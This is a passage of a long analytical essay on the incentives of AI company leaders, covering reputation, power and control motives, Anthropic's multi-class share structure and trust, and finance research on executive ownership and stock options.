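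The founder of an AI company can use their reputation to raise capital for another. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and helped found Safe Superintelligence. By September it had raised $1 billion, with about ten employees and nothing to sell. Investors reportedly valued it at $5 billion then and at $32 billion the following April. Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, and her company, Thinking Machines Lab, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had released a product. Anthropic's founders had raised $124 million in 2021, within months of leaving OpenAI.

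This money belongs to the companies, not the founders. But $2 billion buys only a sixth of a company worth $12 billion, and the founders and staff can keep much of the rest. A founder who kept 30 percent would own shares worth $3.6 billion on paper, about as much as Altman's fortune.

Altman could probably earn at least as much if he left OpenAI. Within three days of the board dismissing him in 2023, Microsoft offered him a job running a new AI research group. His reputation comes largely from OpenAI's success, so the company has already given him something very valuable without giving him any shares.

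Another popular product might add little to Altman's reputation because investors already have a firm opinion of him. In Holmstrom's model, a good year hardly changes a veteran's wages for the same reason. OpenAI's collapse, however, would probably change investors' opinion a great deal. His reputation may therefore give him a stronger financial reason to protect the company than to make it move faster.

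The sums Sutskever and Murati raised show what investors will pay for experience at OpenAI, but they don't explain why either of them worked there or left. Sutskever was a celebrated researcher before OpenAI existed, so he might have raised a large sum without joining it. People who leave and fail to find investors also get much less publicity, so these cases are a poor guide to what a typical leaver can expect.

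Safe Superintelligence also promised to release no products until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. Someone in a hurry to make money would be unlikely to choose that plan. But investors put in $1 billion after hearing it, so a reputation for caution may attract capital.

### What outsiders can see

Career concerns motivate a manager only when the work affects what outsiders observe. Outsiders can see an AI company's launches, user numbers and valuation, but they usually can't see how carefully it checked a model. If a chief executive spends two months fixing a flaw that nobody outside would have noticed, outsiders see only that the product is late.

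Accidents do reveal carelessness, but a clean record is only weak evidence of care. Suppose that a careful chief executive has a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year, that a careless one has a 5 percent chance, and that outsiders initially consider the two types equally likely. After a year without an accident, they should be 51 percent sure that the executive is careful. After ten such years, they should still be only about 60 percent sure, and strong sales in a single quarter can improve the executive's reputation more than those ten years of care.

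Managers may also avoid finding out how well they have done. Holmstrom treats each investment as a test of the manager's judgement. Suppose a manager has a 50 percent chance of being talented and must choose between two projects, each with a 50 percent chance of success. A talented manager would succeed at the first 90 percent of the time, and an untalented one 10 percent. For the second, the figures are 55 and 45 percent.

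Suppose a manager can choose between two projects. If the first succeeds, employers become 90 percent sure that the manager is talented, and if it fails, only 10 percent sure. The second moves them only to 55 or 45 percent. Employers' average estimate is the same for both projects, so a manager who dislikes risk will prefer the second even if the first would earn the company more. Such a manager would rather do neither, and can tell the board that nothing was worth investing in. Holmstrom also describes a case in which managers can't prove how promising a project is, and even those who don't mind risk end up refusing to invest.

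Caution about reputation could delay a risky product, but it could just as easily lead a chief executive to avoid an independent safety test. A rigorous test shows how well the company has been doing its job, while a vague internal review barely changes anyone's opinion. An executive worried about reputation has a reason to choose the review and to keep quiet about whatever it finds.

The incentive reverses if investors reserve their money for people they consider exceptional. If they give $2 billion only to founders they think are at least 80 percent likely to be talented, the manager in the example has an even chance of $2 billion from the first project and no chance from the second. Holmstrom notes that rewards which rise steeply with talent make managers less averse to risk, and that undervalued managers may take risks to show their ability. In the AI industry, this would make newcomers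 bolder than people like Altman, who are already above the threshold and could fall below it.

Concern for their reputation can also make executives copy one another. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed why a manager might ignore their own judgement and do what other managers do. If talented people tend to reach the same conclusions, someone who disagrees looks less talented, and someone who fails along with the others can blame bad luck. A chief executive who released a model after the same few weeks of testing as every competitor would be less exposed to blame if it caused harm. One who tested for six months when no competitor did, and found nothing wrong, would look slow. The same pressure would favour caution if the other companies were cautious.

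### When reputation rewards caution

A reputation for being trustworthy is also worth money. Hospitals and banks don't want to buy from a reckless supplier, many researchers don't want to work for one, and regulators watch it more closely. In the accident example, a single serious accident would cut outsiders' confidence that the chief executive was careful from 50 percent to about 17 percent. If that cost the executive $1 billion in future opportunities, carelessness would carry an expected cost of $40 million a year:

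(0.05 − 0.01) × $1 billion = $40 million

An executive who cared only about money would still take the risk if haste brought in more than $40 million a year. But the prospect of losing that much is a real deterrent, whether or not the executive owns any shares.

Reputation works best as an incentive when people can quickly trace harm to the decision that caused it. An air crash is public, and investigators usually establish why it happened. If an AI model made fraud slightly easier all over the world, people might take years to notice, and longer to show which company's model was responsible. By then the chief executive might have left with an excellent reputation. Published results from independent tests would help, since outsiders could reward care without waiting for an accident.

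Investors in a new company are also not usually the people a dangerous product would hurt. Boeing removed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, after two crashes of its 737 Max aircraft had killed 346 people. Fourteen months later, he raised $240 million from investors for a company set up to buy another business. Adam Neumann lost his job running the office-rental company WeWork in 2019, when its plan to list on the stock market collapsed. In 2022, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz put about $350 million into his next company. Both men lost powerful jobs, and other disgraced executives may have tried to raise money and failed. But these cases show that investors will sometimes back an executive after a serious failure if they expect to profit.

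Reputation is weakest as a deterrent against the worst accidents, because nobody can lose more than their whole reputation. A chief executive whose product killed a thousand people would probably never run a large company again, and the reputational penalty would be no greater if it killed a million.

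## Power, control and the work itself

An executive who wants no more money still has reasons for doing the job, and some of those could make them less careful than money would. The third premise of the no-equity argument, that someone with no money to gain is not moved by money, could be true of a chief executive who takes reckless risks to stay in charge.

People who suggest a motive other than money usually name power, status, interest in the work or belief in a mission. These motives often go together, but they would lead to different reactions if a competitor built a safe and useful AGI first. Someone who believed in the mission should be glad. Someone who wanted power would be unhappy, because another person would now be making the decisions. Someone who wanted status would mind coming second, and someone who loved the research would mostly care whether there were still interesting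 problems to work on.

They would also feel differently about slowing down. If every AI company paused for a year, none would fall behind, so people who wanted power or status would lose fairly little, while a scientist who lived for the work might hate the pause. If only one company paused, its chief executive would fall behind, which is what a person who loves power or status fears most. A believer in the mission could support or oppose pausing alone, depending on how much harm they expected competitors to do with their lead.

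### What the people who hire executives think

Alex Edmans, Tom Gosling and Dirk Jenter (2023) surveyed about 200 directors and 160 investors in Britain for *CEO Compensation: Evidence from the Field*. Both groups thought intrinsic motivation, or wanting to do the job well for its own sake, and personal reputation motivated chief executives more than incentive pay did. They also thought pay mattered partly because executives want to feel fairly treated, so some of what looks like a desire for money is a desire for recognition.

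The survey supports Altman's claim that people work hard for things other than money. It is weaker evidence about an executive with no equity, because the directors were describing chief executives of listed companies, most of whom already have shares or bonuses. Directors may also think too well of people they appointed.

Studies can put a price on these motives. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern surveyed biologists who had several job offers. Among offers to the same person, those from employers who let their scientists publish research paid roughly a quarter less. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz let people either make a choice themselves or hand it to a partner, and found the terms on which each person was indifferent between the two. They then offered each option's payoffs as a lottery that involved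 no decision. The lottery with the payoffs from handing over the choice was worth about a sixth more, so people had given up that much money to make the choice themselves.

The sums in the laboratory were small, and people who run AI companies presumably chose a job that involves making decisions, so they may value control much more than the average volunteer. *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky, 2006) found that people who felt powerful were more optimistic about risks and more willing to take them. If that holds for executives, power could be a worse motive than money, because it would also distort their judgment of risk. But the finding comes partly from experiments that made people feel powerful for a few minutes, and many results from such experiments have failed to replicate.

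### What Altman says about himself

Altman said in 2023 that he got "a lot of selfish benefit" from running OpenAI, and the benefits he named involved more than one motive. One was impact, which could mean either power or the mission. Another was access that put him "in the room for interesting conversations", as Robison reported it, which is partly about status and partly about curiosity.

In 2026 Mark Guiducci of Vanity Fair asked Altman whether he did the job for power. According to Dina, Altman said that "would be closer to true", then added that no other job was as interesting or had as much impact, and that he wanted to leave a mark. He seems to have meant that power was closer to the truth than money, which is not the same as agreeing that he wants power. Wanting to leave a mark is also different from wanting the world to go well, because it requires being personally responsible for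 the result.

Power is an unflattering motive to admit to, which makes the answer a little more believable than a claim to love the work. But Guiducci supplied the word, and Altman had just said that people distrusted him for seeming to want nothing, so he might have found it useful to confess to something. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), after a series of experiments, that people are often wrong about the causes of their own behaviour and give whatever explanation sounds plausible. Altman could therefore be honest but mistaken about his motives.

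Altman's colleagues had wondered about his motives long before journalists did. In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating over the for-profit arm, Sutskever emailed Altman and Musk on behalf of himself and Brockman. He told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons had changed. He asked whether AGI was really Altman's main motive and how it connected to his political goals. He also told Musk that the proposed structure could give Musk absolute control over AGI. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit.

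Sutskever and Brockman were bargaining for their own positions, so they weren't neutral. But their email is good evidence that people who knew Musk and Altman well worried more about control than about money.

### What founders give up to be in charge

Barton Hamilton's *Does Entrepreneurship Pay?* (2000) used a 1980s survey of American men to compare earnings from self-employment and paid jobs. After ten years in business, the typical self-employed man earned 35 percent less than he could have expected after ten years in a job. The gap didn't seem to come from less able workers choosing self-employment, so Hamilton concluded that many people accept lower pay to be their own boss.

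Tobias Moskowitz and Annette Vissing-Jørgensen studied investments instead of earnings in *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment* (2002). Business owners had on average more than 70 percent of their private holdings in a single company that they helped to run. They should expect a higher return for taking that much risk, but private businesses had returned no more than the stock market. Owners may have accepted this because they love control or because they were overconfident.

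Later work weakened both findings. Katya Kartashova's *Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited* (2014) repeated Moskowitz and Vissing-Jørgensen's calculation with newer data and found that private businesses did much better than the stock market between 1999 and 2007. The original result had depended heavily on the 1990s, when share prices soared. Ross Levine and Yona Rubinstein's *Smart and Illicit* (2017) showed that "self-employed" covers two very different groups. Those who had set up a corporation typically earned more than comparable employees, while those who had not, such as many odd-job men and small shopkeepers, earned less.

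Technology founders belong to the first group, and their returns are very uneven. In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (2010), Robert Hall and Susan Woodward found that founders backed by venture capital made an average of $5.8 million when their company was sold or listed, but almost three-quarters of them made nothing. Someone who accepts those odds may love control, love gambling, or expect to be among the founders who make money.

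Noam Wasserman more directly studied founders who had to choose between wealth and control. A founder who needs money or experienced managers can usually get them by giving up board seats or the job of chief executive. *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017) compares 6,130 American start-ups by how much control their founders had kept. Each additional level of control, such as holding the top job or controlling the board, was associated with a valuation 17 to 22 percent lower. At those rates, if a start-up without founder control were worth $100 million, a similar one whose founders had kept both the top job and control of the board would be worth $61 million to $69 million.

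Keeping control may not have caused the lower valuations. Investors compete to get into the best start-ups, which also attract the best outside managers, so founders of mediocre ones may keep control because no investor or outside manager wants it. Wasserman's pattern is also a poor guide to the largest AI companies, since Anthropic's founders have kept control of a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

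Altman gave up the money and kept the job, which is some evidence that he preferred control. But he already had a fortune from elsewhere, so this was a smaller sacrifice for him than it would have been for most founders.

### What buyers pay for control

Private benefits of control are what a person gains from running a company that the other owners don't share, such as power, status or favourable deals. They are hard to observe, but they should affect what buyers pay for shares. Someone who buys enough shares to control a company gets these benefits as well as a share of the profits, while someone who buys a few shares on the stock exchange gets only a share of the profits.

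Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales used this difference in *Private Benefits of Control* (2004). They collected 393 sales of controlling stakes in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000, and compared the price per share that the buyer paid with the price on the stock exchange just after the announcement:

value of control = fraction of company sold × (buyer's price − market price) / market price

If a buyer pays $12 a share for 40 percent of a company whose other shares trade at $10, control is worth 8 percent of the company (0.4 × 2/10). The average across all the sales was 14 percent. Country averages ranged from −4 percent in Japan to 65 percent in Brazil, and the United States average was about 1 percent.

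The American figure suggests that courts and a free press stop most controllers from taking much out of a company. Control may still be worth a lot to the person who has it, because buyers pay only for benefits they can take over, which excludes a founder's pleasure in running a company they created. Dyck and Zingales also studied ordinary companies, where being in charge brings a large office and some local importance. The head of a leading AI company meets presidents and may help to decide how a very powerful technology develops. Even 1 percent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation would be $8.5 billion, more than twice Altman's fortune.

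### Votes without ownership

In a simple company each share carries one vote, so control costs money. A person who wants half the votes has to own half the shares. Companies can separate voting power from ownership by issuing shares with different voting rights.

Zuckerberg owns about 13 percent of Meta, but nearly all his shares carry ten votes each, while the public's carry one. His share of the votes is therefore:

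(10 × 13) / (10 × 13 + 87) ≈ 60 percent

Mark Zuckerberg can elect Meta's whole board by himself, and the other shareholders cannot remove him. Proposals to give every share one vote have failed despite winning majorities among those shareholders.

In 2025, 41 percent of companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Lichtenberg (2026) reported these figures, from the finance professor Jay Ritter, in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

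Musk has tried to get more votes at Tesla, the carmaker he runs, which has only one class of stock. In January 2024, when he owned about 13 percent, he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 percent of the votes, and that with less he would rather build such products elsewhere. He thought 25 percent would give him influence while still letting the other shareholders overrule him. In November 2025 shareholders approved a grant that could bring him to roughly that level if he met a series of targets. Shortly before the vote, he told investors that he didn't plan to spend the money but wanted a strong influence over the "robot army" Tesla might build.

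Ordinary shares bring both money and votes, so you can't tell from a request for them which one a person wants. Musk said in 2024 that he would accept shares with extra votes instead, but that he had been told Tesla couldn't create them after its listing. That makes his explanation that he wanted votes more credible. The demand is no less worrying, though, because he was using power he already had to get more, by threatening to take Tesla's most promising products elsewhere.

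### Who pays for a controller's mistakes

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019) that control becomes more dangerous as the controller's stake shrinks. Following Jensen and Meckling, they reason that a selfish controller who owns a fraction α of the company will make a decision that costs the company D dollars whenever the controller's private benefits exceed α × D.

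An ordinary manager with a small α risks dismissal, or a takeover by someone who would run the company better, but a controller with most of the votes does not. Bebchuk and Kastiel found that the rules of most American companies with two classes of share would let the controller keep control even if their stake fell below 10 percent.

Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise the issue, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). Zuckerberg owns 13 percent of Meta, so he bears at most $2.3 billion of the cost. The other shareholders, who couldn't outvote him, bear up to $15.7 billion.

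Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie tested the argument on American companies in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009). At companies where insiders' share of the votes far exceeded their share of the ownership, chief executives were paid more and were more likely to make acquisitions that lost money for shareholders. In Ritter's figures, however, technology companies that listed with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points. But investors let founders keep control when the company is already very attractive, so founder control may not have caused the higher returns. Three years is also too short to include most of the decline that Bebchuk and Kastiel worry about, when the founder is older and the market has changed.

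### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's seven founders together own just under a tenth of the company, a smaller share than Zuckerberg owns of Meta. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* described Amodei's stake as one of the smallest in decades for a founder taking a company public as its chief executive. To keep control, the founders created a class of shares that has voting rights but no financial value.

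Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9 percent of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
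| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, however many other shares Anthropic issues. The founders decide by majority how to vote it. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) pointed out that any four of them can therefore control the share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's.

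Amodei therefore has much less personal power than Zuckerberg. He needs three other founders to agree before he can use the share, and the other six can use it against him. This protects against one person's vanity, but less well against a mistake common to all seven, who left OpenAI together and have worked closely ever since.

The general vote elects only three of the seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, under rights it has had since February 2026. The trust has places for five trustees, who must have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own successors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described the original design, in which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first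 and a majority later.

### Who can overrule whom

Suppose the trustees decided that Amodei was rushing a dangerous model and wanted to remove him. They couldn't stop the release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade the four directors they had elected, or replace them with people who agreed. Those four could then outvote the other three and dismiss him.

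The founders couldn't block this with their 50.1 percent, because it gives them no say over the trust's four seats. But they might be able to overrule the trust if the employees joined them, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The trustees could then prevail only if the founders disagreed among themselves or the employees refused to support the founders.

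The people who could overrule the trust also have the most money at stake in Anthropic. The founders' shares and the staff's options would lose value if the trustees held back a profitable product. Many employees joined because they care about safety, so they might side with the trustees, but a structure that depends on their support is weaker than one in which the trustees' decisions are final.

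Before the listing, investors had a similar power. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School studied the earlier terms, under which a large enough majority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Fried thought this sensible. He expected trustees who could lose their positions to push the company in their preferred direction but stop before investors revolted. That is a reason for investors to feel safe, but also a reason for anyone counting on the trust in an emergency to worry, because investors would be most likely to revolt then.

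The trust's majority has also depended on filling its seats. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, points out that this left the trust with three of the six remaining directors, and that the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, then, Amodei could have won a vote that divided the trust's directors from everyone else. There is no sign that he needed to. The trustees let their majority lapse by failing to fill one seat, which suggests that they either trusted the founders or didn't expect to need the majority.

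The founders also have some informal influence over the trustees. They helped choose the first ones, and trustees must now notify the board's nominating committee of new appointments. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei would sit on that committee, which gives her a chance to object but not a veto. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier had also found no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model, so Dario Amodei and his colleagues may often make that decision before any director votes.

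The founders' control can end. A founder can lose their place in the company that holds the Class F share by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The share disappears once that company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover, and the trust would still elect a majority of directors. Zuckerberg, by contrast, would not have to give up his votes if he stopped running Meta.

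### Does control protect a mission?

Anthropic tells investors that its structure may lead to decisions that reduce the value of their shares. Defenders of the structure consider this its purpose. If shareholders could elect the board, they could replace anyone who delayed a profitable model for safety reasons, and a buyer could take over the company and drop its mission. Founders can also be more patient when shareholders can't outvote them.

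Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula counts both for and against this reply. Amodei owns about 1.4 percent of Anthropic, so a decision that costs the company $10 billion costs him $140 million, whether the money goes on a vanity project or a careful delay. Lichtenberg calculated that a founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote. The same decision would then cost Amodei only $2.8 million. A founder who keeps control with a small stake loses little money by doing what they want, which helps safety only if they want safety.

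This is why the founders' other motives matter more than they would at an ordinary company. Shareholders would normally stop a chief executive who wasted money on glory, but also one who was unusually careful. Anthropic has removed most of that pressure. If its founders care mainly about the mission and judge it well, the public is better off. If they have come to enjoy being at the front of the race, or have persuaded themselves that the mission requires it, shareholders can't correct them and only the trust can try to.

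Fried and Reiter doubt that control by people with a mission even serves the mission. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social aims. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever shares. Unilever responded in 2022 by giving the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

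Gioino reported that Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the months after the decision. The decision can't explain all of the fall, since Unilever also warned of rising costs that week and made an unpopular takeover bid the following January. But the directors owned none of the company and had little reason to consider the cost before acting. Their α in the formula was zero, as it is for Anthropic's trustees and, excluding his fund, for Altman.

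The example fits AI only loosely. The Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to make a political statement with a product that harmed nobody outside the dispute, and their failure changed little. Trustees who stopped a dangerous model for even a few months might achieve something worthwhile, whatever happened to them later.

OpenAI's directors used their formal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and he had no votes to resist with. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. His power came from people who would follow him and investors who wanted him back, so it would not have shown up in a list of shareholders.

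If OpenAI gave Altman a 7 percent stake, he would gain many billions of dollars but little more formal control, because the OpenAI Foundation would still appoint and remove every director. Musk asked Tesla for shares because he wanted the votes. Altman's only reasons to want OpenAI shares would be the money or the appearance of being an ordinary chief executive, since he would keep his current power with or without them.

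## What owning shares does to an executive's decisions

If OpenAI's board gave Altman shares, his decisions would probably change, and the form of the grant could matter as much as its size. Good studies show that stock options lead chief executives to take more financial risk, and that companies invest less when their chief executive's shares are about to vest. The evidence that plain share ownership improves company performance is weaker. In the 2008 crisis, banks whose chief executives had the most money tied to the share price did, if anything, worse than other banks.

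### Why comparing companies can mislead

Comparing the performance of companies whose chief executives own more or fewer shares doesn't by itself show what ownership does, because boards choose pay to suit the company. A drug developer that depends on risky projects may pay in options because it wants its chief executive to take risks, while an electricity supplier may prefer a salary. A researcher who compared the two would find that options are associated with risk, even if they had no effect on anyone's decisions. Executives also choose their employers, and someone who likes taking risks is more likely to accept the drug developer's offer.

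In a review of the field, Carola Frydman and Dirk Jenter found it "extremely difficult to interpret any observed correlation" between pay and company results as cause and effect (quoted in Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, *Equity Vesting and Investment*, 2016).

Boards seem to fit pay to personality. *The Effect of CEO Risk Tolerance on Pay Adjustment Decisions* (Wang, Rajwani and Benischke, 2026) studied American companies from 1992 to 2019, when courts in some states began to accept the "inevitable disclosure doctrine". This doctrine lets a company stop an employee from joining a competitor if the new job would inevitably reveal the company's secrets. After a state's courts accepted it, boards became more likely to increase equity incentives for extraverted chief executives, especially at companies that were doing badly. If those companies then took more risks, it would be hard to say whether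 the cause was the equity or the chief executive's personality.

Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to a company's prospects changes what its chief executive stands to gain. Only these studies give much support to claims about cause.

### Do owners run companies better?

The most famous study of ownership and performance is not a natural experiment. Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, took 371 of the largest American industrial companies in 1980 and compared the fraction of shares that each board owned with a measure called Tobin's Q:

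Q = market value of the company / cost of replacing its physical assets

A company with a high Q is worth much more than its buildings, machines and inventory, perhaps because it has good managers. The average Q in the sample was 0.85. As the board's stake rose from nothing to 5 percent, Q rose by 0.062 for each percentage point, so a company whose board owned 5 percent had a Q about 0.3 higher than one whose board owned almost nothing. Between 5 and 25 percent, Q fell by 0.016 per point, and by 25 percent that advantage was gone. Above 25 percent, Q rose again by 0.008 per point.

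Morck and colleagues suggest that owning more shares has two effects. It always gives managers more reason to raise the company's value, as Jensen and Meckling argued, but it also makes them harder to remove. Between 5 and 25 percent ownership, the harm from this added security outweighs the benefit of the stronger incentive. Beyond 25 percent, managers are already about as secure as they can be, so only the incentive keeps growing. Morck and colleagues also found that older companies had a lower Q when a member of the founding family was one of the two top officers, which fits the idea that people can become entrenched through status as well as votes.

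This curve can't reliably show what stake is best for a chief executive. The figures cover whole boards, including outside directors, though the top two officers' stakes showed a similar pattern. Boards owned more than 25 percent at only 52 of the companies, so the final rise is based on little data. Morck and colleagues chose 5 and 25 percent as the turning points mostly because they fitted the data best, and had no strong theoretical reason for them.

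Thirty years later, however, *Why are Firms with More Managerial Ownership Worth Less?* (Fabisik, Fahlenbrach and colleagues, 2018) found that companies whose managers and directors owned more were generally worth less for their size. Its sample was much larger, with almost 57,000 yearly observations on 8,049 American companies from 1988 to 2015. When the researchers kept only large companies, like those in the older studies, value again rose as ownership increased from low levels.

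One explanation is that a company's success leads its managers to own less of it. Managers usually hold more shares when a company lists than they want to keep, and they sell when they can. Selling is easy if the company does well, because many investors trade its shares, but hard if it does badly, because few people want them. After some years, managers have small stakes in the successful companies and large stakes in the struggling ones, even if the stakes had no effect on how the companies were run.

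Fabisik and colleagues tested part of this with two stock market reforms that made some companies' shares easier to trade. Managers' ownership fell more at the companies that benefited most. This is decent evidence that ease of selling changes ownership, which makes simple comparisons of ownership with company value hard to trust. Anthropic could soon be another example. If its shares do well, its founders will find it easy to sell, and by 2036 it might be a very valuable company whose founders own little of it.

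One way around the problem is to study later returns. A company's share price already reflects what investors know about its quality, so buying shares in well-run companies shouldn't bring unusual profits. But in *CEO Ownership, Stock Market Performance, and Managerial Discretion*, von Lilienfeld-Toal and Ruenzi (2014) found that between 1988 and 2010, companies whose chief executives owned more than 10 percent of the shares returned 6.2 percentage points a year more than shares of their type would normally earn. When larger companies counted for more in the average, the figure was 3.5 points.

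Von Lilienfeld-Toal and Ruenzi found that the extra returns were no larger at companies that outsiders understood poorly, such as those that few analysts followed. This suggests that these chief executives did not keep their shares simply because they knew their companies were about to do well. The returns were larger where the chief executive had more freedom to act, and strongest where competition and outside supervision were weak. The chief executives who owned shares also paid themselves less, kept overheads lower and were less inclined to expand the company for its own sake.

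This makes it more believable that ownership improves performance, but nobody assigned the stakes at random, and someone who keeps a tenth of a company may differ from other managers in many ways. Shareholders benefit when an owner cuts unnecessary overheads, but a chief executive could also see a team that tests products for dangers as an overhead.

Altman is in a similar position to the chief executives in this study who owned no shares in their companies. Von Lilienfeld-Toal and Ruenzi also tested betting against those companies while buying the ones whose chief executives had large stakes, and the profits were about the same as from buying alone. This implies that the companies whose chief executives owned no shares earned roughly normal returns. Investors may already have been paying less for those companies' shares because they expected weaker incentives, but the companies did not then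 do worse than investors expected.

### Why options reward volatility

Uncertainty makes a stock option more valuable because the option brings gains but no losses. Suppose a company's shares trade at $10 and its chief executive has options to buy a million of them at that price. Under a careful plan, the price will certainly rise to $11. Under a bold plan, it has an equal chance of going to $18 or $2, an average of $10.

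A shareholder should prefer the careful plan, which is worth a dollar a share more. For the chief executive, it brings a profit of $1 million. The bold plan brings $8 million half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of $4 million:

0.5 × ($18 − $10) × 1 million + 0.5 × 0 = $4 million

Options give less extra reason to gamble when the purchase price is far below the share price. With options to buy at $1, the chief executive would make $10 million from the careful plan and an average of $9 million from the bold one, and so would prefer the careful plan, as the shareholders do. Anthropic's employees can on average buy so far below the market price that their options work almost exactly like shares.

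Options can make an executive more careful. They tie more of the executive's wealth to the company, and an executive who dislikes risk may respond by trying to keep the share price steady. Theory therefore doesn't predict whether granting options will increase risk overall.

Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, used the timing of option grants to measure their effect on the risks chief executives take. Many American boards used to set option grants for several years at a time. Under one kind of plan, the chief executive received options of the same total value every year, perhaps $2 million, until the plan ended and the board set a new and usually higher figure. If earlier plans began in 1990 and 1992, the next was due in 1994. The jump in options in 1994 would then result from the plan's schedule rather than from events at the company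 that year.

Other boards granted a fixed number of options each year. When share prices rose across an industry, each new option was worth more, so these chief executives received more valuable grants, while competitors on fixed-value plans did not. Shue and Townsend compared how the two groups responded to the same rise, which gave them another test that relied on different assumptions.

The data covered chief executives of large and medium-sized listed companies from 1992 to 2010, and both tests gave similar answers. Granting 10 percent more options raised the volatility of the company's shares, or how widely their price swings, by 2.8 to 4.2 percent. A share that normally varied by 30 percent a year would then vary by about 31 percent. When a new plan was due to begin but option pay did not rise, risk did not change either, which suggests that the options caused the increase.

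Nearly half of the extra volatility came from borrowing. If a company worth $100 million has no debt and loses $10 million, its shareholders lose 10 percent. If it owes $50 million, the shareholders' stake is worth $50 million, and the same loss costs them 20 percent. A chief executive can therefore make shares more volatile by borrowing, without changing what the company makes. Shue and Townsend found no clear effect on investment.

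The effect was about twice as large in finance and high technology as in other industries, but the researchers warn that a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. It is therefore weak evidence that the effect is larger at AI companies.

Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, criticised an early draft of Shue and Townsend's paper because boards might have considered the likely effect on risk when choosing a plan's type or length. The final version assumes only that the exact year of each increase is unrelated to other changes in risk, not that boards chose plans at random. For the result to be wrong, the paper's two tests would also have to err in the same direction for different reasons.

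The carcinogen study by Gormley and colleagues uses sudden bad news instead. The US government publishes a list of substances known to cause cancer. When it adds a chemical that a company's workers have already handled, the company may face lawsuits and new rules. The study used 32 such additions after 1983 and counted a company as affected if at least 5 percent of workers in its industry had been exposed. A typical legal bill would come to about 5 percent of a company's assets.

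Boards responded quickly by making new grants less sensitive to the share price and its volatility, but the chief executives' total holdings took three to five years to change much. Here the risk came first and the pay followed, which is why simple comparisons of pay and risk mislead.

The slow adjustment also made it possible to study the executives. Their existing options dated from before the bad news, so boards could not have granted them in response to it. Share prices became more volatile at the affected companies, and the increase was about 50 percent larger where the chief executive's holdings rewarded volatility one standard deviation more strongly (a standard deviation measures how much something typically varies). Chief executives with stronger rewards for volatility also cut debt less, built up less cash and made smaller cuts to research spending.

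Boards may have given more options to people who were already bolder. Gormley and colleagues reply that a board might equally give the most options to a timid manager who needed encouragement, and their results held when they allowed for age, time in the job and lasting differences between managers. *CEO compensation incentives and playing it safe* describes a related finding by Low (2009): after companies gained protection from takeovers, chief executives whose pay gave little reward for volatility reduced risk. The paper also cites studies that found no such effect from options, so the question isn't settled, but the two natural experiments are good evidence that options cause some extra risk-taking.

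An AI company that discovered a dangerous ability in its model would be in a similar position to the companies that learned their chemicals caused cancer. At those companies, chief executives with more stock options did less to protect the company's finances. That finding is based on debt and cash reserves, so it doesn't show whether they also did less to protect their workers.

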